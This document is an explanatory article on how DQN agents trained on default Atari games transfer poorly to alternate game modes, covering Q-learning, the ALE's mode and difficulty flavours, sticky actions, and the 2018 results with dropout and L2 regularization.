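# Testing Atari agents on alternate game modes: how DQN fails to transfer and what dropout and L2 regularization change

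## How a DQN agent learns an Atari game and how it is scored

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console released in 1977. Since 2013, AI researchers have commonly tested learning programs on its games, mostly through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that lets a program play the games through screen images, joystick actions and scores. Many cartridges hold several versions of one game, which a player selects with switches on the console. Since 2017, programs have been able to select them too. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained a program called DQN (deep Q-network) on the standard version of four games and then had it play other versions, where it mostly scored badly. They also tried two common remedies, dropout and L2 regularization, and found that these helped most when the program continued training on the new version.

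Reading those scores takes some knowledge of how DQN learns and of the rules under which researchers measure it.

### Agent, reward, episode and score

DQN is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step of a game, the agent receives the recent screen images, chooses an action (a joystick position, with or without the fire button) and gets a reward, which in the ALE is the change in the game's score. An episode is one game from reset to game over, and the agent's score for the episode is the sum of its rewards. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross several lanes of traffic, each crossing earns one point, so a score of 30 means 30 crossings before time runs out.

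Score is the usual measure of an agent's skill, but it is a rough one. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can score points by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human would consider the aim of the game.

During training the agent works towards a slightly different quantity, the discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

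$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

DQN uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a point that is 100 decisions away counts for about 0.37 of a point now. According to Machado and colleagues, agents generally do better when they train with discounting, even though the final score is not discounted. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1 during training. This let them use the same settings for every game, but it meant that a 30-point alien in Space Invaders gave the agent the same training reward as a 5-point one.

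### One Q-learning update, worked through

A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is an estimate of the discounted return that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as it can afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values could simply take the action with the highest one. Q-learning improves the estimates one step of play at a time. Say the agent took action a in situation s, received the reward r and arrived in situation s′. The rule computes a target, y, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it:

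$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(y - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The target y is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action, b, in the next situation. The error, y − Q(s, a), is the target minus the old estimate. The step size α sets how much of that error the update corrects.

This example applies the rule to Freeway with made-up numbers. The chicken stands just below the far kerb, and the current estimated value of "up" is 2.0. The agent presses up and earns 1 point, and the chicken reappears at the bottom of the screen, where the best action has an estimated value of 3.0. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the error is 1.97. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.97 = 2.197.

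One step earlier, a lane lower, "up" earned nothing and had an estimate of 1.9. If "up" is also the best action at the kerb, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 2.197 ≈ 2.175, and the estimate rises to about 1.93. After enough updates, credit for the crossing spreads back down the road to the chicken's starting position. When a game ends, there is no next situation, so the target is just the last reward.

### From a table to a network

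A program could keep Q-values in a table if the game had few situations. Atari games have far too many: the console's memory holds 1,024 bits, which allows up to 2^1024 states. DQN therefore computes its Q-values with a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to shrink the average squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b;\theta^-)$$

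Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights. In the Freeway example the squared error is 1.97² ≈ 3.88, and a training step shifts the weights so that the output for "up" moves from 2.0 towards 3.97. Mnih and colleagues limited the error to between −1 and 1 so that a single large error could not change the weights too much. Updating a table changes only one entry, but updating a network changes weights that it uses for every screen, so its estimates for other screens shift too. Any ability DQN has to handle an unfamiliar screen comes from sharing weights in this way.

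Sharing also makes learning unstable, so Mnih and colleagues added a replay buffer and a target network to stabilize it. The replay buffer stores the last million steps of play, each as a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. Every update draws 32 of these steps at random. Training on steps in order would feed the network long runs of near-identical examples. It would also reinforce the agent's current behavior. An agent that favors moving left, for example, would see and learn from mostly the left side of the screen. The target network is the older copy θ⁻. Without it, an update that raised the estimate for one step would usually also raise the estimate for the next step, and therefore the target for the first. The copy stays fixed for many updates and is then replaced with the current weights. Scores dropped when Mnih and colleagues disabled either the replay buffer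 or the target network.

### The 2015 network and its eighteen actions

Farebrother and colleagues kept the 2015 design. Preprocessing shrinks each screen to 84 × 84 pixels of brightness, after taking the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames, because some Atari objects appear only on every other frame. The network's input is a stack of the last four such images, from which it can pick up the direction in which things move. Three convolutional layers follow, which slide small pattern detectors across the image:

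| Layer | Size | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 |
| Fully connected 1 | 512 units | 512 |
| Fully connected 2 | one unit per action | 18 Q-values |

The network has about 1.7 million weights, roughly 95% of them in the first fully connected layer. The last layer outputs a Q-value for every action at once, so the agent needs only one pass through the network per decision.

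The 18 actions are the nine joystick positions, each with and without the fire button. Mnih and colleagues had given the network only the actions that work in each game, between 4 and 18 of them. Farebrother and colleagues always offered all 18, as Machado and colleagues recommend, so the agent must learn that most of them are useless in Freeway.

DQN chooses actions with an "epsilon-greedy" rule, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. Without the random actions, the agent would never discover that an action it had neglected was better. In the 2018 experiments, ε fell from 1.0 to 0.01 over the first million frames and stayed there, so that one choice in a hundred was random.

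Later agents have overtaken DQN at Atari. DeepMind (2020) reported that its Agent57 beat the human benchmark even on the hardest games. Among agents that learn from a single stream of play, the one in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) has since set a new best on ten of the most difficult games.

### The scoring rules

Because the emulator inside the ALE is deterministic, the same button presses always produce the same game, and an agent can score well by memorising a good sequence of presses. Machado and colleagues built a program called the Brute that records every sequence it has tried and replays the best one, with an occasional random change. After 50 million frames, the Brute scored 1,432 points at Space Invaders to DQN's 673, and 6,909 at Asterix to DQN's 3,501.

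Their remedy is sticky actions. On every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the one it executed before:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

With sticky actions, a new action takes effect at once three times in four, and the chance that it fails for five frames in a row is about one in a thousand. But the same sequence of presses can now play out differently each time. The Brute's score fell to 148 at Space Invaders and 308 at Asterix, while DQN's barely changed (687 and 3,123). Farebrother and colleagues used sticky actions throughout.

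They also took other rules from Machado and colleagues. An episode ends at game over, and the agent gets no signal when it loses a life. Each reported result is an average over 100 episodes, and then over five runs, meaning five agents trained separately from different random starting points. They don't pick out the best run or the best moment in training. The spread between runs can be large. In Machado and colleagues' DQN results at 50 million frames, the standard deviation across runs was 0.7 on a mean of 31.7 in Freeway, but 3,722 on a mean of 11,564 in HERO, a cave-rescue game. A difference of two thousand points between two sets of HERO agents could easily be luck, and Machado and colleagues warn that five runs may be too few to detect real differences.

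Such rules change scores about as much as better algorithms do. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) retested Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, under rules with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no signal for lost lives. Its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% of the human world record. The drop is nearly as big as the gap they measured between DQN and Rainbow under equal rules. So Atari scores from different papers are comparable only where the rules match.

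Farebrother and colleagues measured training time in emulator frames, which run at 60 per second. They used a frame skip of 5, meaning that the agent chooses an action on every fifth frame and the emulator repeats it in between. A training run of 50 million frames therefore contains 10 million decisions and equals between nine and ten days of play at normal speed. The network gets one gradient update for every four decisions, or 2.5 million updates in total. Each update draws 32 stored steps, so the network trains on each step about eight times on average. Mnih and colleagues also report training for 50 million frames, but they were counting decisions at a frame skip of 4. Their run was therefore 200 million emulator frames, or 38 days of play, four times as long as the 2018 runs by Farebrother and colleagues.

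### Overfitting, and why the same game hides it

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Its results on the training data keep improving while its results on new data stall or get worse. In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples labeled with correct answers, researchers detect overfitting by testing the network on examples held back from training.

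Atari research mostly had no equivalent. An agent trained on Freeway was also tested on Freeway, with the same cars in the same lanes at the same speeds. An agent that had learned to watch for gaps in the traffic and one that had learned habits that happened to fit these particular cars would both get a high score, so the score could not be used to distinguish them. Sticky actions help only in part, because they prevent an agent from relying on a memorised list of button presses but do not change the cars. Farebrother and colleagues think reinforcement learning researchers had made so little use of the standard defences against overfitting because they tested agents in the same environment they trained them in.

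Alternate versions of a game can serve as the held-back examples in two ways. In a zero-shot test, the agent plays the new version with its weights frozen, so its score depends entirely on what it learned before. In fine-tuning, the agent continues training on the new version, starting from the weights it learned on the old one.

Zero-shot testing and fine-tuning are both usually compared with training from scratch, in which a new agent with random weights learns the new version directly. In theory, this agent's score is an upper limit for the zero-shot score, but DQN may not learn a given version well in 50 million frames. The fair comparison for fine-tuning is less obvious. An agent trained for 50 million frames on the old version and 50 million on the new one has had 100 million in all, and whether the first 50 million should count depends on whether the agent would have been trained on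 the old version anyway.

### L2 regularization and dropout

Regularization is the general name for techniques that hold a network back from fitting its training data too closely. L2 regularization does it by charging for large weights. In supervised learning, with m examples, inputs X_i, correct answers y_i and network outputs f(X_i; θ), training minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(y_i, f(X_i;\theta)\big)$$

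where ‖θ‖² is the sum of all the squared weights, L measures the error on one example, and λ sets the price. If two inputs carry the same information, a network can put a weight of 2 on one of them or a weight of 1 on each. The output is the same, but the sum of squares is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. The penalty thus favours solutions that spread their reliance over many inputs, and a weight that does little to reduce the error shrinks towards zero. If λ is too high, the network can't fit even what it ought to learn.

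At every training step, dropout sets the output of each unit in a chosen layer to zero with probability p. Because the network must produce a good answer with a random part missing, it can't rely on a handful of units, which makes it harder to memorise individual examples. Normally, all units are active at test time. A network with dropout usually needs more training steps to reach the same level, which matters when training is limited to 50 million frames.

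## Game modes and difficulty switches in the Arcade Learning Environment

The original Atari cartridges included alternate versions of their games, which can be held back from training and used to test an agent. Variety was a selling point, and an Atari sales catalogue advertised 27 variations of Combat, the game that came with the console. The console's game select switch steps through a game's numbered versions, called modes, which may differ in objects, speeds or rules. A separate difficulty switch makes one more change, which in almost all games makes play harder.

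In his 2017 post *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, Bellemare pointed out that AI agents had until then played only the easiest levels of the 60 available games. Version 0.6 lets a program set both the mode and difficulty switches, and he called each combination of the two a flavour. Farebrother and colleagues abbreviate flavours, so m4d0 stands for mode 4 at difficulty 0. In all four of their games, the default flavour is m0d0, on which researchers normally train and score agents.

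### What researchers were supposed to do with it

Bellemare suggested using the flavours to study transfer learning, where an agent uses what it learned on one task to learn another faster. He also suggested lifelong learning, where tasks keep arriving, and meta-learning, where an agent practises on many tasks to get quicker at picking up new ones. The simplest proposal was to train on one mode and test on the rest.

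Earlier attempts to transfer learning from one Atari game to another had covered only about a dozen games, mostly similar ones, and usually needed an expert network trained in advance. If two tasks differ too much, training on the first can make an agent worse at the second, which researchers call negative transfer. Machado and colleagues thought this was less likely between flavours of one game, because the situations an agent meets in them are so closely related, and so they expected transfer to be easier there.

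Their paper introduced the flavours but didn't report any agent's scores on them. Farebrother and colleagues reported the first scores in 2018. They also tried MAML and Reptile, two meta-learning methods that look for starting weights that adapt quickly to a new task. Neither gave positive results.

### Selecting a flavour, and how many there are

The Farama Foundation now maintains the ALE, and in the documentation for version 0.11 a flavour is two arguments in one line of Python:

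```python
env = gymnasium.make("ALE/Freeway-v5", mode=4, difficulty=0,
                     full_action_space=True, frameskip=5)
```

The last two arguments reproduce rules from the 2018 experiments. According to Farama Foundation's *Space Invaders* page, the v5 environments already use the same sticky actions, but their default frame skip is 4. The argument for the full action space matters because the ALE leaves out actions that do nothing in a game by default, and this reduced set can differ between flavours, according to Farama Foundation's *Environments* page. A network with one output per action might then not fit the flavour it is supposed to transfer to. Programs that use the ALE directly call setMode and setDifficulty, which appear in Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*.

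The mode numbers are not always consecutive, and the default is not always 0. Breakout accepts 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 44. Centipede accepts only 22 and 86, and Pooyan starts at 10, so a script that used m0d0 for every game would request a flavour that does not exist in those two.

In 2017, Machado and colleagues listed the modes and difficulties of all 60 games, leaving out modes that only two people can play. Twelve games have only one flavour, or combination of mode and difficulty. The other 48 have 414 in total, an average of 8.6 per game, but they are unevenly spread. Asteroids has 66, Space Invaders and Bank Heist have 32 each, and 28 of the 48 games have four or fewer. Each of the 48 needs one flavour as its default, which leaves 366 for testing. The current documentation covers more than 40 further games and lists four difficulties for Pong, up from two in 2017.

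### The flavours of four games

Farebrother and colleagues used 13 of the 77 flavours available in Freeway, Space Invaders, Breakout and H.E.R.O. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) later covered all 72 flavours of the first three games. They used the game manuals to work out which design choices the makers had combined in each flavour.

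**Freeway** has eight modes and two difficulties. The road has ten lanes, and a game lasts two minutes and sixteen seconds. The modes combine four levels of traffic with either constant or randomly changing vehicle speeds. A vehicle that hits the chicken knocks it back one lane at difficulty 0 and back to the kerb at difficulty 1.

The traffic levels differ in the number, speed and type of vehicles. According to Activision's *Freeway Instructions*, the leaflet that came with the cartridge in 1981, Game One has only cars, which are sparse and fairly slow. Game Two has denser, faster traffic, with trucks in one of the centre lanes. Game Three has trucks in both centre lanes, and they move faster than any vehicle in the first two games. In Game Four every lane has trucks, some of which move at a quarter of the speed of others.

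**Space Invaders** has 16 modes, made from four on-off changes to the default. The three shields that protect the player's cannon can move from side to side (M), the aliens' bombs can zigzag (Z) or fall faster (F), and the aliens can be invisible (I), in which case hitting one briefly lights up the others. In the table by Rusu and colleagues the mode number works like a binary code. With each letter equal to 1 if the change is on and 0 if it is off,

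$$\text{mode} = M + 2Z + 4F + 8I$$

Mode 1 has only moving shields, and mode 15 has all the variations. Difficulty 1 widens the cannon, which makes it easier to hit, and doubles the number of flavours to 32.

By the same formula, the invisible aliens appear in modes 8 to 15 in the software. Bellemare listed them as modes 9 to 16, which fits counting from one. Farebrother and colleagues describe mode 9, one of their test flavours, only as the mode with hidden aliens, but its shields also move, because 9 is 8 + 1. An agent that scores badly there has therefore had to cope with two changes.

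**Breakout** has 12 modes and two difficulties. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. There are three sets of rules:

- Under the standard rules, the player has five balls with which to clear two walls.
- Timed Breakout has one wall, which the player must clear as fast as possible, and shows the time on screen in place of the score.
- In Breakthru, the ball passes through the bricks instead of bouncing off them.

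Each set of rules comes in four forms: plain, with a ball the player can steer in flight, with a ball the player can catch and release, or with an invisible wall that lights up briefly when a brick is destroyed. Mode 12, used in the 2018 experiments, combines the standard rules with the invisible wall. Difficulty 1 makes the paddle a quarter narrower.

**H.E.R.O.** has five modes and one difficulty. The player flies through a cave to rescue a trapped miner, then repeats this in a harder cave. The modes differ only in their starting level. The default starts at level 1, mode 1 starts at level 5, and the later modes start in further steps of five. A good enough agent would reach all of these levels in the default game, so H.E.R.O. is a different kind of test from the other three games. The rules stay the same, but the agent may start at a level it has never reached.

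### What the changes ask of an agent

Most flavours belong in more than one row of this table because the game designers had no reason to vary one thing at a time.

| Change | Freeway | Space Invaders | Breakout | H.E.R.O. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What appears on screen | trucks, more vehicles | wider cannon | narrower paddle, clock in place of score | caves and enemies of later levels |
| How things move | faster traffic, random speeds | moving shields, zigzag or fast bombs | ball that passes through bricks, or that the player can steer or catch | harder obstacles |
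| What a mistake costs | the whole crossing instead of one lane | no change | no change | no change |
| What the player must remember | nothing | where the invisible aliens are | which bricks are left | the layout of partly hidden rooms |

Farebrother and colleagues emphasise changes in appearance. They want an agent to ignore differences on the screen that do not matter. In Freeway, for example, a truck is longer than a car, but the chicken has to avoid both.

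Changes in movement or penalties are harder to ignore because they alter the correct Q-values. A Q-value depends on everything that happens afterwards, so a change in one part of a game can shift the correct Q-values everywhere, as Rusu and colleagues note. Freeway's difficulty switch is an example. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chicken needs four decisions per lane and a car hits it in the last lane. At difficulty 0 it can still finish the crossing in about 8 decisions, so with DQN's discount factor of 0.99 the coming point is worth 0.99^8 ≈ 0.92. At difficulty 1 it needs about 40, and the point is worth 0.99^40 ≈ 0.67. A collision reduces the value of the coming point far more at difficulty 1, but the screen before the collision looks the same at both difficulties. No network that sees only the screen can output the correct Q-values for both, although the best action will often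 be the same.

Invisible objects are a particular problem for DQN because the four images it receives cover only about a quarter of a second, so it has no record of a flash older than that. Bellemare therefore wrote that Breakout's later modes require memory. This claim may be too strong, since the more advanced agent that Rusu and colleagues trained scored about the same with visible and invisible bricks.

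### The traffic in Freeway's mode 4

Farebrother and colleagues give two contradictory descriptions of Freeway's mode 4. In their list of flavours, they describe it as almost identical to mode 1, which has heavier and faster traffic with some larger vehicles, except that vehicles can switch between two speeds. In their discussion of the results, they write that mode 4 has exactly the same sprites as the default and differs only in that some cars speed up and slow down.

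The second description is correct. Activision numbered the games from one and the ALE numbers them from zero, so mode 4 is Game Five. Games Five to Eight have the same amounts of traffic as Games One to Four, in the same order, but the speeds change at random. Game Five is therefore the default, Game One, with random speed changes. The table by Rusu and colleagues gives the same description, default traffic with varying speeds.

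This affects how to read the 2018 results, because mode 4 is the Freeway flavour on which the default-trained agents did best. It has the same thin traffic they trained on, and only the speeds change, so the result is not evidence that DQN can cope with the new vehicles and denser lanes of mode 1.

### The case for using old game modes as a test

Researchers who build their own test variants, as Witty and colleagues did with adjustable versions of the Atari game Amidar, can easily pick changes that suit the method under test without meaning to. Farebrother and colleagues argue that the cartridge modes avoid this problem because their designers made them decades earlier to entertain people and knew nothing about learning agents. The Freeway leaflet supports that account. In it, Activision advised beginners to start with Game One at the easier difficulty and then move on to "tougher highways",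 and offered a club emblem to anyone who managed 20 crossings in Game Three or Game Seven. Rusu and colleagues add that skill at the default game should be useful in the variants, since the makers meant players to progress from one to the other.

The argument applies to the design of the flavours but not to the choice among them. Farebrother and colleagues picked 4 games out of 48 and 13 flavours out of 77, and another selection might have given better or worse results. Using every flavour of a game, as Rusu and colleagues did, removes most of that freedom, though researchers still have to pick the games.

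Designing the variants for human players also has drawbacks. They are mostly harder than the default, so a low score can mean that the agent failed to generalise or that the game is more difficult. Only a comparison with training from scratch can distinguish the two. Freeway's traffic levels also change vehicle type, density and speed together, so a low score on mode 1 does not show which change was responsible.

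Farebrother and colleagues also argue that the flavours of a game could not differ very much because the console had so little memory. They give its RAM as 2 KB, but it has 128 bytes, according to the Farama Foundation documentation. The correct figure makes their argument stronger, at least for the part of a game that changes during play, since the position of every car and the score have to fit into those 128 bytes.

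But even with little memory, game modes can differ substantially in play. One setting can hide every alien in Space Invaders. Rusu and colleagues doubt that the flavours of a game can be treated as having the same dynamics or even the same set of possible situations. Some flavours also give the player abilities that the default lacks, such as catching the ball. "Small variation" describes m4d0 in Freeway fairly well, but it fits Breakthru much less well.

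The other weakness, which Farebrother and colleagues concede, is that each game has fewer than ten flavours, while competing tests can use algorithms to generate as many new levels as a researcher wants.

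## DQN agents trained on the default game and tested on other modes

In work presented at a 2018 NeurIPS workshop, Farebrother and colleagues first tested zero-shot transfer. They trained DQN agents for 50 million frames on the default flavour of Freeway, H.E.R.O., Breakout and Space Invaders. Each agent then played 100 episodes on each of the other flavours chosen for its game, nine in all, taking a random action 1% of the time. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on each of the nine flavours, also for 50 million frames.

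After training, the agents played the default games competently, averaging 31.4 crossings in Freeway, 9,034 points in H.E.R.O., 72.5 in Breakout and 699 in Space Invaders. The Freeway and Space Invaders scores are close to those Machado and colleagues got from DQN after the same amount of training, so these were typical DQN agents.

The table below gives their scores on the nine new flavours, with standard deviations across the five runs in brackets. The percentage is the default-trained score divided by the from-scratch score. The last column is the single-action baseline, the score from always pressing the best button.

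| Flavour | Change from the default | Trained on default | Trained from scratch | Percentage | One button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | denser, faster traffic with trucks | 0.2 (0.2) | 4.8 (9.3) | 4% | 5.0 |
| Freeway m1d1 | the same, and a collision costs the whole crossing | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) | none | 4.2 |
| Freeway m4d0 | cars change speed at random | 15.8 (1.0) | 29.9 (0.7) | 53% | 7.5 |
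| H.E.R.O. m1d0 | starts at level 5 | 82.1 (89.3) | 1,425.2 (1,755.1) | 6% | 76 |
| H.E.R.O. m2d0 | starts at level 10 | 33.9 (38.7) | 326.1 (130.4) | 10% | 12 |
| Breakout m12d0 | invisible wall | 43.4 (11.1) | 67.6 (32.4) | 64% | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | moving shields | 258.9 (88.3) | 753.6 (31.6) | 34% | 193 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | moving shields, wider cannon | 140.4 (61.4) | 698.5 (31.3) | 20% | 181 |
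| Space Invaders m9d0 | moving shields, invisible aliens | 179.0 (75.1) | 518.0 (16.7) | 35% | 175 |

In eight of the nine flavours, agents trained on the default game scored below agents trained from scratch on those flavours, and in the ninth both scored practically nothing. Machado and colleagues had expected transfer between flavours to be fairly easy. Dropout and L2 regularization raised some of the default-trained agents' scores but left most of them low.

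Farebrother and colleagues give the most attention to Freeway m4d0, which has the same cars in the same lanes as the default, but some of the cars speed up and slow down. A simple policy of going up while avoiding the cars would work in every flavour of Freeway. An agent that had learned this policy should have lost little in m4d0, but the agents lost half their score.

### Which of the gaps are larger than chance

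With five runs per score, some of these gaps could be luck. A rough check is to divide the difference between two averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{scratch}} - \bar{x}_{\text{default}}}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{scratch}}^2 + s_{\text{default}}^2)/5}}$$

Here x̄ is an average score and s is its standard deviation. With so few runs, a t below about 2.8 is weak evidence of any difference. The value of t is 26 for Freeway m4d0, between 10 and 18 for the three Space Invaders flavours, and about 5 for H.E.R.O. m2d0, so those five gaps are real. The evidence is weak for Breakout m12d0 (1.6), H.E.R.O. m1d0 (1.7) and Freeway m1d0 (1.1).

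The two lowest percentages in the table, 4% and 6%, come from two of the noisiest comparisons. The default-trained agents certainly did badly in both, but it is uncertain how well an agent trained from scratch would typically do, because the from-scratch scores varied so much from run to run.

### Whether the new flavours are just harder

In four flavours, DQN agents trained from scratch scored about as well as agents trained and tested on the default game. The from-scratch agents scored 29.9 on Freeway m4d0, against 31.4 on the default, and 67.6 on Breakout m12d0, against 72.5. In Space Invaders, the scores were almost identical for m1d1, and the from-scratch agents did slightly better on m1d0, where the only change is moving shields (754 against 699). Agents trained on the default game got between 20% and 64% of the from-scratch scores when tested on these four flavours. Difficulty therefore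 does not explain their low scores, and some of what they learned on the default game did not carry over.

The results on the other five flavours are less clear. Space Invaders m9d0 is harder for DQN, which reached 518 when trained there from scratch, so part of the fall from 699 to 179 comes from the invisible aliens. The H.E.R.O. flavours skip the early levels, where the default-trained agents earned their points, so a comparison with the default score of 9,034 means little.

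Freeway's mode 1 has a different problem. Agents trained from scratch, whose score is in theory the upper limit, averaged only 4.8 in m1d0, slightly below the 5.0 crossings of the single-action baseline, and zero in m1d1. The standard deviation in m1d0 was 9.3, nearly twice the average. Since scores cannot be negative, the most likely explanation is that one run learned to cross the road and scored above 20, while the others scored almost nothing.

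An agent in Freeway earns no reward until it reaches the far side, and an agent playing randomly probably seldom gets across in dense traffic. Even in the default flavour, DQN runs start improving at different times. After 10 million frames, Machado and colleagues' five runs averaged 13.8 crossings with a standard deviation of 8.1, and by 50 million frames the spread had almost disappeared. In mode 1, most runs had apparently not started improving when training stopped.

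The flavour is learnable. The more advanced agent that Rusu and colleagues trained from scratch, with four times as many frames, reached 25.8 crossings in m1d0. The default-trained DQN agents' 0.2 crossings are less than 1% of that score, compared with the 4% in the table. The percentages for mode 1 therefore reflect DQN's poor learning from scratch more than transfer.

Later researchers avoided the problem of difficulty by making games easier. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced software that alters the gameplay or colours of Atari games, for example by making the opponent in Pong lazy. The researchers trained agents on the original games with PPO, which adjusts the agent's choice of actions directly instead of through Q-values. On the altered games, the agents' scores mostly fell, while most human players' scores rose. *HackAtari* also cites a finding that agents trained on Pong relied heavily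 on the position of the opponent's paddle and not on the ball, which suggests a reason for the drop.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) later reported a larger test of this kind. Its agents trained only on the original games and then played versions that were simpler or differed in ways that should not matter, such as colour. Their scores dropped sharply on many of the simpler versions. The two studies show that agents trained on one version of an Atari game can fail on another that is no harder. They used different agents and game changes from those in the table, so they cannot settle how much of a given loss there comes from difficulty.

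### Comparing the agents with one held button

Farebrother and colleagues list the scores from repeating a single action in an appendix, but do not compare them with the transferred agents' scores. The default-trained agents scored lower than this baseline in three flavours (Freeway m1d0 and m1d1, and Space Invaders m1d1), about the same in two (H.E.R.O. m1d0 and Space Invaders m9d0), and higher in the other four (Freeway m4d0, H.E.R.O. m2d0, Breakout m12d0 and Space Invaders m1d0).

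The baseline of holding one button has a small advantage, since it requires knowing which button is best in the new flavour. The agents' deficit in Space Invaders m1d1, about 40 points, is smaller than the standard deviation of their scores, so it could be chance. Chance can't explain the deficits in Freeway. The best button in every flavour of that game is almost certainly "up", and an agent holding it in m1d0 crosses about five times per game despite being knocked back by traffic. The trained agents averaged about one crossing every five games.

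An agent that kept going up but could no longer dodge would have scored about the same as holding the up button. The agents scored 0.2, so they must have spent much of the game not going up.

DQN's Q-values offer a possible explanation. In the default game, a trained agent crosses roughly once every 50 decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of its situation just after a crossing is about

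$$\frac{0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99^{50}} \approx 1.5$$

and it climbs to about 2.5 just before the next one. If the agent waits for one decision, all its later crossings come one decision later, which multiplies their value by 0.99. When the lane ahead is clear, "up" is therefore better than waiting by only about 1%, or 0.015 to 0.025 in absolute terms. The network can learn so small a difference on screens it has seen many times. On a screen full of trucks, its outputs only have to be off by a few hundredths, in different directions for different actions, for waiting or going down to come out on top.

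Farebrother and colleagues do not report which actions the agents chose in the new flavours, so this is a conjecture. It would explain why the agents did much worse in mode 1, where the screens look different, than in mode 4, where the vehicles are the same.

### How the scores changed during training

The scores in the table come from the end of training. To see how scores changed during training, Farebrother and colleagues saved a copy of the network every 500,000 frames, or 100 copies per run. They tested each copy for 100 episodes on the other flavours, while training continued only on the default. If the agents were overfitting, their scores on the other flavours should rise at first and later fall, even as their scores on the default kept improving.

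In Freeway, Farebrother and colleagues found that agents at first improved in mode 1 (m1d0 and m1d1) as they improved on the default. Their mode 1 scores later fell, to almost nothing by 50 million frames. In m4d0, the score rose and then levelled off, so the later training neither helped nor harmed the agents. Farebrother and colleagues call Freeway the most pronounced case of overfitting in their study. They saw no clear rise and fall in the other three games, which they attribute to flavours that differ more from the default in dynamics and gameplay.

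The single-action baseline suggests a possible cause of the hump. In the default flavour, holding "up" makes 23 crossings, compared with 31.4 for a trained agent. Going up is therefore easy to learn first, and it works to some extent in any traffic. The last eight or so crossings require timing, which the agents practised only against the default traffic. If they replaced a crude but general habit with a precise one that fitted only that traffic, their scores in mode 1 would rise and then fall this way, even if they had memorised nothing.

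"Overspecialised" describes the Freeway agents better than "overfitted". In supervised learning, the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples, and a falling test score means that the model has begun to learn accidents of its sample. The default traffic in Freeway is the same in every game rather than an accident of a sample, and the agents' improvement on it was real. As they got better at the default flavour, they got worse at a different game, for which some of the correct Q-values are also different.

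But the criticism of DQN holds whichever name is used. An agent that watched for gaps between vehicles would have done well in both flavours, and practising one would not have made it worse at the other. The m4d0 result supports the criticism without relying on the hump, because the from-scratch score in that flavour is reliable and the traffic differs only in speed.

The lack of a hump in the other games is weak evidence against overspecialisation. A hump can appear only if what the agent learns early on is general enough to earn points in the new flavour. In H.E.R.O., the new flavours start at levels the agents had not reached, so the agents may have learned nothing that earned points there. An agent can also specialise from the start, in which case its score on the new flavour stays low throughout training.

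The curves show that the table's 0.2 for Freeway m1d0 is the score after the fall, and that a copy of the network from earlier in training would have done better. The standard response in supervised learning is early stopping, which ends training when the score on held-back data begins to drop. Doing that here would mean using the test flavour to decide when to stop, so the result would no longer be a fair zero-shot score. A researcher could use one flavour to pick the stopping point and another to test, though the scores on Freeway's flavours do not all fall at the same time, and the m4d0 score had not fallen at all by the end of training.

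### H.E.R.O. and memorised routes

In H.E.R.O., agents trained on the default flavour reached at least level 3 and sometimes level 4. Mode 1 starts at level 5, which adds very little that is new, but there the agents averaged 82 points, about what holding down one button earns. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the agents were perhaps memorising particular routes through the caves instead of learning a policy that could solve each level.

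Farebrother and colleagues' DQN agents cannot have been replaying a fixed series of button presses in H.E.R.O., because they reached level 3 with sticky actions switched on, and sticky actions defeat agents that do this, such as the Brute. Machado and colleagues also compared their sticky-action scores for DQN across 60 games with scores published earlier, and saw a decrease only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. The earlier experiments used other rules, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that DQN depended on exact repetition in H.E.R.O.

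An agent could still rely on memorization in a looser sense. The caves of the early levels are the same in every game, and sticky actions only push the player slightly off course. The agent could therefore learn what to do on each familiar screen, and on similar ones, without learning in general how to fly around obstacles or blast through walls. Such an agent would play well up to level 4 and fail at level 5.

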